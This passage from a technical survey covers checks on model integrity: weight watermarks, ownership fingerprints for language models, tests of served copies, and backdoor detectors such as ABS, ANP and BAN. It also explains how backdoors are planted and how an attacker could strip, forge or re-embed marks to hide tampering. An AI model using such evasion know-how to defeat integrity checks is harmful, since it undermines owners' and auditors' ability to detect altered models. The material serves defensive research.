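The owner then counts how often each of these integers occurs. Suppose five weights give 150, 151, 151, 152 and 151, so the most common value is 151, and no weight has the value 153. The owner moves every value between 151 and 153 up by one, which changes 152 to 153 and leaves 152 free. Each 151 can now store one bit by staying at 151 for a 0 or becoming 152 for a 1. To store the bits 101, the owner changes the list to 150, 152, 151, 153 and 152. In the earlier example weight, storing a 1 changes 0.01234 to 0.01244.

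To read the message, the checker takes each 151 in the list as a 0 and each 152 as a 1. Subtracting one from every 152 and 153 then restores the original list. The checker also needs the settings, such as which channels and digits the owner used. The method stores these in the last binary digit of some weights and uses the start of the message to save the digits it replaces.

Guan and colleagues recovered the original weights without error in all five image classifiers they tried. The mark barely affected accuracy. ResNet152 ranked the right label among its top five for 85.9% of images before marking and for 85.7% to 86.0% after, depending on which layer was marked. One layer could hold 88,474 bits, far more than the 256 in a hash.

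The mark, like an ordinary hash of the file, detects a change to a single bit but can't distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning. It also doesn't locate the change, a problem Guan and colleagues left to future work.

The scheme's security argument relies on the difficulty of finding two models with the same hash, but an attacker who knows the scheme and its settings could get around this by restoring the original weights, planting a backdoor, then computing and embedding the new hash. The owner could prevent this by embedding a digital signature that only they can produce. But a signed hash published next to the file would give the same protection without changing the weights, so the watermark's main advantage is that it can't get separated from the model.

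### Locating the altered weights

In *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) replace the less important bits of every 32-bit weight with two checks. One is a checksum of the weight itself. The other combines the weight's leading bits with those of its neighbour in a secret shuffled order. Unlike a hash of the whole file, these checks show which weight was altered, and the neighbour's stored bits help to restore it approximately. They calculate that a changed weight has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checks. Recovery worked well in the larger networks as long as the attack had altered no more than 20% of the weights in the tested layer.

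The checks take up so much of each weight that they initially cut ResNet50's accuracy from 73.9% to 58.3%. Gao and colleagues then tuned one remaining bit per weight, which raised accuracy back to 74.0%. Current language models usually store weights in 16 bits or fewer, so checks of this size would not fit.

### Fingerprints for language models

Some ownership fingerprints require no change to the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes HuRef, a 2024 method that uses the weights to compute quantities that stay the same when someone reorders the weights. Later methods such as *SELF* (2025) use singular values, which also stay the same when someone reorders a matrix's rows or columns. These methods all need access to the weights, so they can't identify a model that is available only through an interface.

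Owners can fingerprint a model by planting behaviour that they can later check by querying it. An early example is Instructional Fingerprinting (2024), which trains a model to give a fixed reply to secret, garbled prompts. These prompts are easy to spot. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 1,302. The paper's own fingerprints, which mix words from less common languages, averaged 96.

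EverTracer (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) identifies a model by what it has memorised, so it doesn't need a set reply. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news articles and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. The test replaces 30% of an article's tokens in several ways and measures how much less probable the suspect finds these versions than the original. The drop is unusually large if the model has memorised the article. Because some articles are more predictable than others, the owner subtracts the drop in a reference model trained on similar articles but not these. The test perturbs the model's input rather than its internals, and it requires access to the suspect's probabilities.

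EverTracer recognised 97% to 100% of the articles in four unmodified models, with the threshold set for at most 5% false positives. Xu and colleagues report that it also works on modified models. A positive result shows that the suspect model has memorised the owner's articles, which a copy with a backdoor could have done just as well. The experiments used public news collections, so another developer's model could in principle have been trained on the same articles.

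*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SimPrint, which encodes an owner's 64-bit signature in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions. Each question has two acceptable answers, and a secret key determines which counts as 0 and which as 1. The original model already gives the answer the owner needs for about half the questions, and the owner edits one layer to change its answers to the rest.

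The 192 bits form 24 groups of eight and include enough redundancy to correct errors. If $e$ groups are wrong and $r$ are unreadable, the owner can still recover the signature whenever

$$2e + r \le 16 .$$

Up to eight of the 24 groups can therefore be wrong. An unmarked model fails because it gets about half the questions wrong, which makes nearly every group wrong.

Hong and colleagues tested SimPrint and Instructional Fingerprinting on the same models. The table gives some of their results, along with Cui and colleagues' results for their own method, LCFEdit. For Instructional Fingerprinting and LCFEdit, the percentages are the share of secret prompts that still produced the set reply. Alpaca is a common fine-tuning dataset. Each merge combines the model in equal parts with another fine-tuned model, using a method called TIES.

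| Fingerprint | Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Merged | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Llama3-8B | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimPrint | Both of these and Llama3.2-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LCFEdit | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 87.8% | – | 94.7% |

SimPrint is the clearest example of a mark whose perfect scores don't show whether the model is intact. As many as 64 of the 192 answers could change, if they fell in the same eight groups, and the owner would still recover the same signature. The number of corrected errors might roughly measure how much the model has changed, but it wouldn't distinguish a malicious edit from routine fine-tuning. The same is true of the drop from 99.6% to 87.8% in LCFEdit.

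Planted replies may also complicate a search for tampering. A secret prompt that produces a set reply fits the definition of a backdoor even if the owner planted it, so a scanner could find a real backdoor that is then wrongly blamed on an attacker. Owners who plant such fingerprints should tell their auditors.

A fingerprint also covers only the model, not the rest of a deployed service. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) points out that fingerprinting cannot detect changes to the prompt, the tools or the documents that a service retrieves, because the model remains the same.

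### Removing and forging marks

Someone who adds a second watermark can damage the first. When Uchida and colleagues embedded another 256-bit message in the same layer as the first, 30.9% of the original bits flipped in a layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in one with 2,304. Even at 30.9%, about 177 of the 256 bits remain correct, whereas chance would give 128 with a standard deviation of 8. The owner could therefore still recognise the mark, though the second message would presumably be recovered more accurately. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several successors to Uchida's method and concludes that none effectively withstands a later class of attacks. Planted fingerprints are also vulnerable to an adversary who knows the scheme. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports near-perfect success in defeating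 most existing methods.

Someone can also falsely claim a model without changing it. Anyone with the weights of an unmarked network can draw a random matrix $X$, see which bits of their message come out wrong, and reverse the signs in those rows of $X$ so that the network appears to contain the message. Hong and colleagues describe the same problem for SimPrint, where a false claimant could choose after the fact which answers count as 0 and 1. Their remedy is for the owner to register a hash of the signature and secret key with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model.

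## Checking a served copy against a known original

An owner who uploads a model to a cloud host can't inspect or perturb the served copy, but still has the original and can send the copy any input. The owner can use the original to find inputs whose answers would change if the weights changed slightly, then store those inputs with the original's answers. Each stored pair is a sensitive fingerprint. If the served copy gives a different answer, someone has probably changed its weights. Unlike watermarking, this method doesn't require changing the model.

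### Inputs whose answers depend on the weights

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, worked out how to find such inputs for image classifiers. Let $f_i(W, x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $W$ gives label $i$ for input $x$. If someone changes the weights by $\Delta w$, then to a first approximation

$$f_i(W + \Delta w, x) - f_i(W, x) \approx g_i \cdot \Delta w, \quad g_i = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial W} .$$

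The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$. If its entries were independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change would be $\sigma^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, by the same argument as for weight noise. Adding this up over the labels and dropping the constant gives the sensitivity of an input:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_i(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert^2 .$$

The owner starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises $S$, stopping before the image looks odd. He et al. allowed up to 1,000 steps and computed $S$ from only the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

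For example, in a two-label classifier with final activation vector $h$ and probability $p$ for one label, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that label's weights is $p(1-p)h$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.018 when $p$ is 0.982. This search therefore favours images that produce strong activations and a $p$ near 0.5. Such ambiguous images also help an owner who sees only labels, because a small shift in $p$ is enough to change the label.

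Real tampering isn't random, so a high $S$ guarantees nothing about a particular edit. A weight that carries the output of an inactive neuron also has a gradient of zero, so small changes to it don't affect the answer. To leave fewer such weights unchecked, He and colleagues generated 100 candidate images and repeatedly picked the one that activated the most neurons not yet covered. Ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons tracked in a face recogniser. The neuron edit in *Lazare, veni foras* could still go undetected if none of the images activates the altered neurons.

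The table shows the share of tests in which at least one label changed. He and colleagues averaged over 10,000 repeats, which varied the choice of images but not the attack.

| Images | Backdoor in face recogniser | Stop sign misread as any other sign | Stop sign misread as 100 km/h limit | Compression from 32 to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 97.9% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 84.7% |
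| 3 | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary test images detected the first stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. When the host returned the top three labels instead of one, a single sensitive image detected all four alterations every time.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compared several ways of choosing inputs for classifiers of handwritten digits. Random test images changed label less than 2% of the time after quantisation, fine-tuning, watermarking or the removal of small weights. In one of the better methods, the owner perturbs the original model internally, by adding a small random number to every weight, and keeps the test images whose labels change. In one network, about half of these images also changed label after fine-tuning.

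Another method alters an ordinary image just enough to push it over the boundary between two labels. In the best case, 86% of these images changed label. Even images of random black and white pixels worked fairly well, probably because training does little to determine a model's answers on images so unlike real data. About 45% of them changed label on a backdoored network, compared with 5% of ordinary test images.

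Some alterations were too small for these methods to detect. When Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below 0.003 to zero in one network, its answers to the test images stayed the same, so an owner who saw only the labels for those images couldn't have detected the change.

### How many queries the owner needs

Suppose an altered model changes its answer to one query with probability $s$, independently for each query. All $n$ answers stay the same with probability $(1-s)^n$, so the chance of detection is

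$$1 - (1 - s)^n .$$

At $s = 0.4$, an owner who sends five queries detects the alteration 92% of the time. At $s = 0.02$, the owner needs 149 queries for a 95% chance of detecting it.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent estimates of $s$ from tests on 270 modified image classifiers, with changes that included backdoors, quantisation and flipped bits. Ordinary images changed label 7.1% of the time, and images made by VerIDeep's method 13.0% of the time. The best method, from *SDBF* (2025), searches for places where the boundary between labels is steep, and its images changed label 49.4% of the time. By the formula, a 95% chance of detection would take 41 ordinary images, 22 VerIDeep images or five SDBF images.

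VerIDeep's 13.0% is far below the 50% to 98% in the original experiments, which covered only a few attacks on mostly smaller networks. The 13.0% figure is the better guide when the alteration is unknown. These rates also assume that the host treats the owner's queries like any others. But Hoque and colleagues prove that greater sensitivity makes such queries easier to recognise.

The formula underestimates detection for VerIDeep, which chooses images that cover different neurons so that together they detect more than independent images would. At $s = 0.503$, the formula predicts 75% detection with two images, but the measured rate was 84.7%. The formula can also overestimate detection when $s$ is averaged over different kinds of tampering. Suppose half of all alterations change 80% of the answers and the other half change none. The average $s$ is 0.4, but five queries, or even a thousand,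 would detect only about 50% of the alterations.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If an intact model gives an unexpected answer to 1% of queries, then 149 queries will produce at least one such answer 78% of the time. An owner who relies on weak queries therefore can't treat a single changed answer as proof of tampering, and needs to check whether there are more changes than an intact model would produce.

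### Fingerprints for models that sample

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even an intact model may answer the same prompt in several ways. In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) account for this by having the owner record the original model's 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt. A first token outside this set counts as evidence of tampering.

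Searching for sensitive prompts with VerIDeep's formula is slow in a large model because it requires differentiating a gradient. ESF instead searches for prompts that increase the length of $h$, the vector that enters the last layer. The gradient of each logit with respect to its own last-layer weights is $h$, so a longer $h$ means a more sensitive logit. For Llama-3-8B, this search took 299 seconds per prompt, compared with 1,017 seconds using the full gradient.

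Bai and colleagues altered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, planting backdoors or rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. With one prompt, detection rates ranged from 43.4% (for 8-bit rounding of Qwen-2.5-7B) to 100%. With five prompts, they were at least 99.2% for every model and alteration. These were fairly large changes, though. The backdoors, for example, came from training on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned.

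ESF raised no false alarms when the host sampled from the top 50 tokens or fewer. When the host sampled from the top 100, the false alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The lower rate with five is puzzling, since ESF flags the model if any of the five prompts fails, which should make false alarms more common.

ESF's prompts are also gibberish, with an average perplexity of about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary instructions. When Bai and colleagues forced the prompts to stay closer to normal text, perplexity fell to 66, but detection also fell, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five.

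*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, describes a later test that allows for a change of temperature. The test uses prompts that the original answers in nearly the same way every time, but for which the entropy of the answers would change quickly if the weights changed. The owner sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules.

The first rule concerns tokens that the original almost never produces. If they have a total probability of 0.1%, one of them should appear within the first 11 queries only about 1% of the time, so the test flags a model if that happens. The second rule looks at the proportions of the remaining tokens. If the original's probabilities are $p_i$, a different temperature can only turn them into

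$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

for some $\beta$. In the photograph example, halving the temperature makes $\beta = 2$ and changes the probabilities of cat, dog and fox to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. No temperature makes fox more likely than dog, so a model that often answers "fox" and rarely "dog" must differ in some other way. The test finds the $\beta$ that fits best and flags the model if the counts still differ too much from the prediction.

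Five RESF prompts detected at least 96.4% of alterations of each kind, with false positive rates of about 0.5% or less. However, those five prompts can require 500 queries, while ESF needs only five.

### Comparing distributions of answers

The owner can also use ordinary prompts and test whether the original and the served copy produce the same distribution of answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin do this with a two-sample test. They collect completions $y$ from the original and $z$ from the served copy, and estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

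$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(y, y')] + E[k(z, z')] - 2E[k(y, z)] .$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two strings are. One version counts the positions where they match, so the MMD is large when strings from different models match less often than strings from the same model.

Suppose every answer is a single letter. The original outputs A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the served copy outputs each 50% of the time. Two answers from the original match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the copy, and the same for one answer from each. The squared MMD is therefore $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$, and it would be 0 if the distributions were the same. To judge an estimate from limited samples, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, randomly split them again many times, and count how often the splits give a value at least as large.

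*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models produced outputs that didn't match the reference weights. As with a hash, a mismatch doesn't reveal the cause.

Bruckner's own test needs only one-word answers to ten requests, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in each of four languages. Models' answers to such requests are biased, and the bias differs between models. When asked for that number in English, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

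The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the 40 prompts. For answer distributions $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m = (p + q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) .$$

With logarithms in base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Bruckner collected 326,047 responses from 165 models for $34.44. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between answers from different models. At the threshold where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight prompts and about 120 queries, both rates were 10.6%.

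These error rates apply to telling one model from another. Bruckner did not measure how often the test detects a backdoored or compressed copy of the right model, which would presumably be much closer to the original.

The reference also has to come from a comparable service. When two providers served what they said was the same model, the median distance rose to 0.227, and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these providers may have been running altered models, but Bruckner notes that authorised quantisation or updated weights could also explain the gaps.

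### BReF and the question of ancestry

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) presents BReF, a method for identifying which known model a suspect model came from. BReF perturbs the prompt and compares how the two models' confidence shifts. It does not perturb the models' internals or test whether a model has been tampered with.

The method uses 971 multiple-choice questions with options A to D. It asks each question once in its original form and once after each of 13 small edits, such as adding a space, doubling the line breaks or writing "(A)" instead of "A." That makes 13,594 queries per model, and each must return the probabilities of all four options. For option $c$ after edit $t$, BReF records the log-ratio

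$$r_{t,c} = \ln \frac{p_c^{(t)}}{p_c^{(0)}} ,$$

where $p_c^{(0)}$ is the probability before the edit. Each question therefore gives a vector of $13 \times 4 = 52$ numbers.

Many questions barely respond to the edits. For each pair of models, BReF multiplies the lengths of their two vectors for every question, takes the square root and keeps the 25 questions with the highest results. A question ranks highly only if both models respond to it. BReF then joins each model's 25 vectors into one long vector, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and compares their directions:

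$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{R_1 \cdot R_2}{\lVert R_1 \rVert \lVert R_2 \rVert}\right) .$$

The result is 1 if all the shifts point the same way and 0 if they are exactly opposite.

For example, on one question, an edit changes the first model's probabilities for options A to D from 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 24%, 12% and 4%. The log-ratios are 0.18 for A and −0.22 for each of the others. The same edit moves a second model from 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% to 52%, 32%, 8% and 8%, giving log-ratios of 0.26 for A and −0.22 for each of the others. The similarity between the two models is 0.99, even though they began with different probabilities. A third model starts with the same probabilities as the first, but the edit lowers A to 40% and raises the others to 36%, 18% and 6%. Its similarity to the first model is 0.01.

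Zeng, Chen and Wu tested 22 models with documented parents against a list of 19 candidates. BReF ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases, while the best earlier method, which compares internal activations, did so in 15. Average similarity was 0.967 for true parents, 0.787 for other models of the same family and 0.532 for models of different families. The AUC was 1.000 for distinguishing true parents from models of different families and 0.897 for distinguishing them from other models of the same family.

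The ranking can be perfect when the AUC is not, because the AUC also compares scores across suspects. If one suspect scores 0.99 with its parent and 0.97 with a sibling, and another scores 0.95 and 0.90, both rankings are correct. But no single threshold separates parents from siblings, because the first suspect's sibling score (0.97) is higher than the second's parent score (0.95). An owner checking one served copy has no list to rank and needs such a threshold, so the AUC of 0.897 is more relevant than the ranking result.

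The direction of the shifts clearly carries information. On the same 25 questions, BReF found all 22 parents, while comparing only the size of the shifts found 14. BReF's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. Comparing the original probabilities without any edits found up to 19 parents, and with only 22 cases, the difference between 19 and 22 isn't statistically significant. BReF's perfect score also depended on the number of questions. It found all 22 parents with 25, 26 and 27 questions, but only 19 with 100. Changing the order of the answer options reduced its score to between 18 and 20.

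Six of the 22 suspects were quantised copies, and BReF matched all six to their parents. Because quantised copies still match, a match does not help an owner catch a host that serves a compressed copy. GaussMark has the same limitation because it also survives quantisation. An owner could try treating any small drop in similarity as a sign of tampering, but Zeng, Chen and Wu did not test this.

### The noise floor

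Like Le Merrer and Trédan, He and colleagues argue that their tests can't produce false alarms because an intact classifier always gives the same answer. But a served model's answers can vary even without random sampling, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. Adding another 1 still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, and the order can also depend on how many requests a server is processing at once.

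These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied. Bruckner also ran the one-word prompts at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely token. Repeated answers from one provider agreed on 90.4% of the prompts. When Bruckner pooled the providers, agreement fell to 84.5%.

This noise especially affects sensitive fingerprints, because a search for inputs that react to tiny weight changes may also find inputs that react to rounding. The owner can run the original on several kinds of hardware and discard any fingerprint whose answer varies, but this will remove some of the most sensitive ones.

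Random sampling adds far more noise than rounding, but the owner can remove most of it if the host cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which the host and the verifier share the random seed, so the verifier can recompute which token the host should have chosen.

Suppose the original model gives "yes" a 60% probability, and a simple sampler outputs "yes" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.60 and "no" otherwise. Rounding on the host's hardware might move this cutoff to 0.601, which changes the answer for 0.1% of random numbers. An altered model with a cutoff of 0.55 would give a different answer 5% of the time. A verifier who knows the sampler's random seed would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one discrepancy within 59 tokens, and rounding would cause a false alarm over those tokens about 6% of the time. Without the seed, the verifier would have to distinguish a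 60% rate of "yes" from a 55% rate, which takes about 1,050 samples for similar error rates.

DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also estimates how much variation an honest server can produce, in order to catch an attacker who steals a model's weights by hiding them in its responses. It tests the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

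Noise also affects owners who can inspect the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines quantised models, whose files can differ without tampering because they were built in different software environments. It defines the detection floor as the smallest amount of tampering that a verifier can distinguish from these differences. With a threshold just high enough to pass five known benign pairs, the test flagged every model in which tampering had altered at least 0.2% of the weights. A small Qwen model has 1.1 billion weights in one format, and 0.2% of those is 2.2 million. By a rough count, rewriting seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model changes fewer than 100,000 weights, though larger changes to each weight would make such an edit easier to spot.

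## Screening an image classifier without the original

Without an untouched copy, someone testing a downloaded image classifier has to judge whether it responds to a disturbance the way clean classifiers generally do. The simplest disturbance is adding noise to the images, which requires no access to the model's internals. Other tests disturb the neurons directly, which can activate parts of the model that ordinary images leave inactive.

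### Titration with noisy images

Erichson and colleagues test a classifier with a method similar to chemical titration. The tester adds noise of strength $\sigma$ to the pixels of many images, records the share of answers with confidence above a threshold $\gamma$, and repeats this with stronger noise. In their experiments, this share rose slowly for clean classifiers but quickly towards 1 for backdoored ones.

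The table gives scores for $\gamma = 0.95$. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The trigger was always a 3×3-pixel patch that made the network output one target label.

| Network and images | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean network | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% (five networks) |
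| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% (five) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% (five) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% and 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6%, 99.9% and 99.9% |

The ResNet's trigger added at most 2 to each pixel value, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 swamps both the trigger and the picture. Noise alone gave nearly the same scores, so the tester needs no images. Each test took less than two seconds, compared with about 1.3 hours per network for Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign a given label to any image.

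PyramidNet was the hardest case. Its score was 99.9% when the target was label 28 or 53, but only 43.6% when the target was label 3, even though the trigger worked 99.8% of the time in all three networks. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing a different target.

Erichson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the target label acting as a "sink" for noisy images. To show this, they trained classifiers with four labels and tracked the average logits of a few images as the noise increased from 0 to 10. The clean network's logits hardly moved, but the backdoored network's drifted towards the target label. Since weak noise leaves the average logits almost unchanged, the drift must come from the network's non-linear response to stronger noise. A plausible reason is that training on the trigger makes the network react strongly to a few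 pixels regardless of the rest of the image, and random noise sets off part of that reaction. The gradients on noisy images support this, as they were especially large at the pixels where the trigger belongs.

Such a network is both fragile and rigid. Noise easily changes its label, but its confidence in the new label is very high.

The test would be less useful in practice than these results suggest, because Erichson and colleagues chose each noise strength after seeing the curves, at a point where the clean and backdoored scores were far apart. The best values ranged from 4 to 100, so a tester with an unfamiliar network would have to guess a value or train clean networks of the same design to find a suitable one. Training them would take far longer than the test itself, which takes two seconds.

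Each row of the table also has only one clean network. Even with no false alarms among five clean networks, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Some clean networks do score high. A clean ResNet became confident on noisy images when tested early in its training.

Changing the temperature could also cause a false alarm. With two labels, halving the temperature raises 81.3% confidence to 95%, so every noisy image previously above 81.3% would count towards the score.

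### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, took the disturbance inside the network. ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation". The tester sets a single neuron's activation to a series of values and watches the logits. For neuron $k$ with activation $h_k$ and label $t$, the effect of setting $h_k$ to $v$ on image $x$ is

$$\Delta_{k,t}(x, v) = z_t(x;\, h_k = v) - z_t(x) .$$

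A neuron is suspicious if setting it to some value greatly raises the same label's logit whatever the image shows. For example, setting a neuron to 10 might raise the cat logit by about 8 on photographs of cats, dogs and foxes alike. But a neuron that detects whiskers might do that in a clean network too. So ABS then searches for an image pattern that activates the suspicious neuron, and checks whether adding this pattern to clean images changes how the network labels them. If it does, the tester has evidence of a backdoor and an approximate copy of its trigger.

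Liu and colleagues tested ABS on six datasets. It used only one image per label and detected more than 90% of backdoors in most cases, and often all of them. Neural Cleanse needed many images and worked well only when the trigger was small.

Stimulating neurons one at a time works best if a single neuron can produce the attacker's label alone. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried ABS on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with more complicated backdoors. One had a trigger that worked only on images from a single class, another had three triggers for the same target label, and the third had three triggers with a different target label each. ABS missed the backdoors in all three, and none of the patterns it reconstructed changed labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backdoors involve several neurons at once. Three classifiers are too few to estimate a detection rate,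 but one would expect these failures from a method that stimulates neurons individually.

*ABS*, the project's code repository, includes an improved version of ABS for the first four rounds of TrojAI, a trojan detection competition. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that covers ABS, adds a separate method for complex triggers. This method compares the features that a trigger adds with those that naturally distinguish two classes.

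### Worst-case noise on every neuron

Wu and Wang call their method adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). It starts from the worst-case noise described earlier, which disturbs all the neurons together. If $L$ is the model's loss on a small set of clean images, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias, the search looks for

$$\max_{\delta,\, \xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta) \odot w,\ (1+\xi) \odot b\big) ,$$

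where $\odot$ means that each of the $n$ neurons has its own multiplier.

This noise can set off a backdoor without the trigger. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the backdoor has a bias of −1.3. On a clean image, its weighted input is 1, so the sum is −0.3 and the neuron outputs zero. The trigger raises the weighted input to 3, so the neuron outputs 1.7. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the search can increase the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, which makes the neuron output $1.4 - 0.78 = 0.62$ on the clean image. If this signal passes through three more neurons whose weights the search has also increased by 40%, it grows by a factor of $1.4^3 = 2.74$ (ignoring their biases) and reaches 1.7, the same value as with the trigger.

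The search formula targets errors in general, not backdoors specifically. But a backdoor is a very efficient way to cause errors, because the same few neurons can push almost every image to the wrong label, and a clean network has no such neurons.

The noise can't activate every dormant neuron. If the bias in the example were −3, the most favourable change would give $1.4 - 1.8 = -0.4$, and the neuron would stay off. An inactive ReLU neuron also has a gradient of zero, so the search gets no information about what activating it would do. The search starts from random noise, though, which may activate neurons close to their threshold. The neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited in language models also stay inactive without their trigger, so the chance of activating them with this kind of noise would depend on how far below the threshold they are.

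Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a fixed patch as its trigger, and one had a trigger that varied from image to image. At every noise limit, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors went to the attacker's label. The clean network's errors also favoured one label, but less strongly, so a tester can't treat every favoured label as a sign of a backdoor.

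The network might have favoured the target label because it was the most common one in the training data, rather than because of the backdoor. To plant the patch backdoor, Wu and Wang had relabelled 5% of the images from the other classes, which left 7,250 training images with the target label and 4,750 with each other label. To test this explanation, they trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, and it had about the same error rate under noise as the ordinary clean network. A backdoored network trained on balanced data still made most of its errors by choosing the target label.

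ANP uses this sensitivity to repair a network. It gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big) \Big] .$$

The first term rewards accuracy without noise, and the second rewards accuracy under the worst noise. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon$ to 0.4. All the masks start at 1. The method then alternates between making the noise more harmful and adjusting the masks to limit the harm. After 2,000 rounds, it removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

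With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the average success rate of six kinds of backdoor from 97.6% to 1.2%, and reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that many of the sensitive neurons carried the backdoors. But Wu and Wang already knew that the networks they were repairing were backdoored, so the results don't measure how often the same sensitivity would lead a tester to wrongly flag a clean network.

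### Adding a feature mask

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses worst-case neuron noise to detect backdoors. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that with noise alone, repeated searches gave very different results, probably because each search starts from a different random point. To make the backdoor's effect stand out, they added a mask to the features, the activations that enter the last layer.

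Let $g(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $f_L$ the last layer and $y$ the correct label. BAN looks for a mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_m\ L\big(f_L(g(x) \odot m),\, y\big) - L\big(f_L(g(x) \odot (1-m)),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

The features that $m$ keeps should be enough for the right answer, while the rest, kept by $1-m$, should lead to a wrong one. The last term penalises a large mask, because without it the mask tends to keep nearly everything and leaves nothing to examine.

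The tester then runs clean images through the network with the neuron noise on, keeping only the features in $1-m$. If the network assigns most of the images to one label, the tester concludes that it has a backdoor targeting that label. In an example from Xu and colleagues using BAN on two small fully connected networks, the backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target label, while the clean one assigned only 419. An even split over ten labels would be 500.

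The main experiment covered 360 CIFAR-10 classifiers of three designs. Each row of the table covers 60 classifiers and shows how many of them each method flagged. BTI-DBF is an earlier detector that also separates features with a mask but adds no neuron noise.

| Classifiers | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF (corrected) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets (small patch) | 56 | 53 | 59 |
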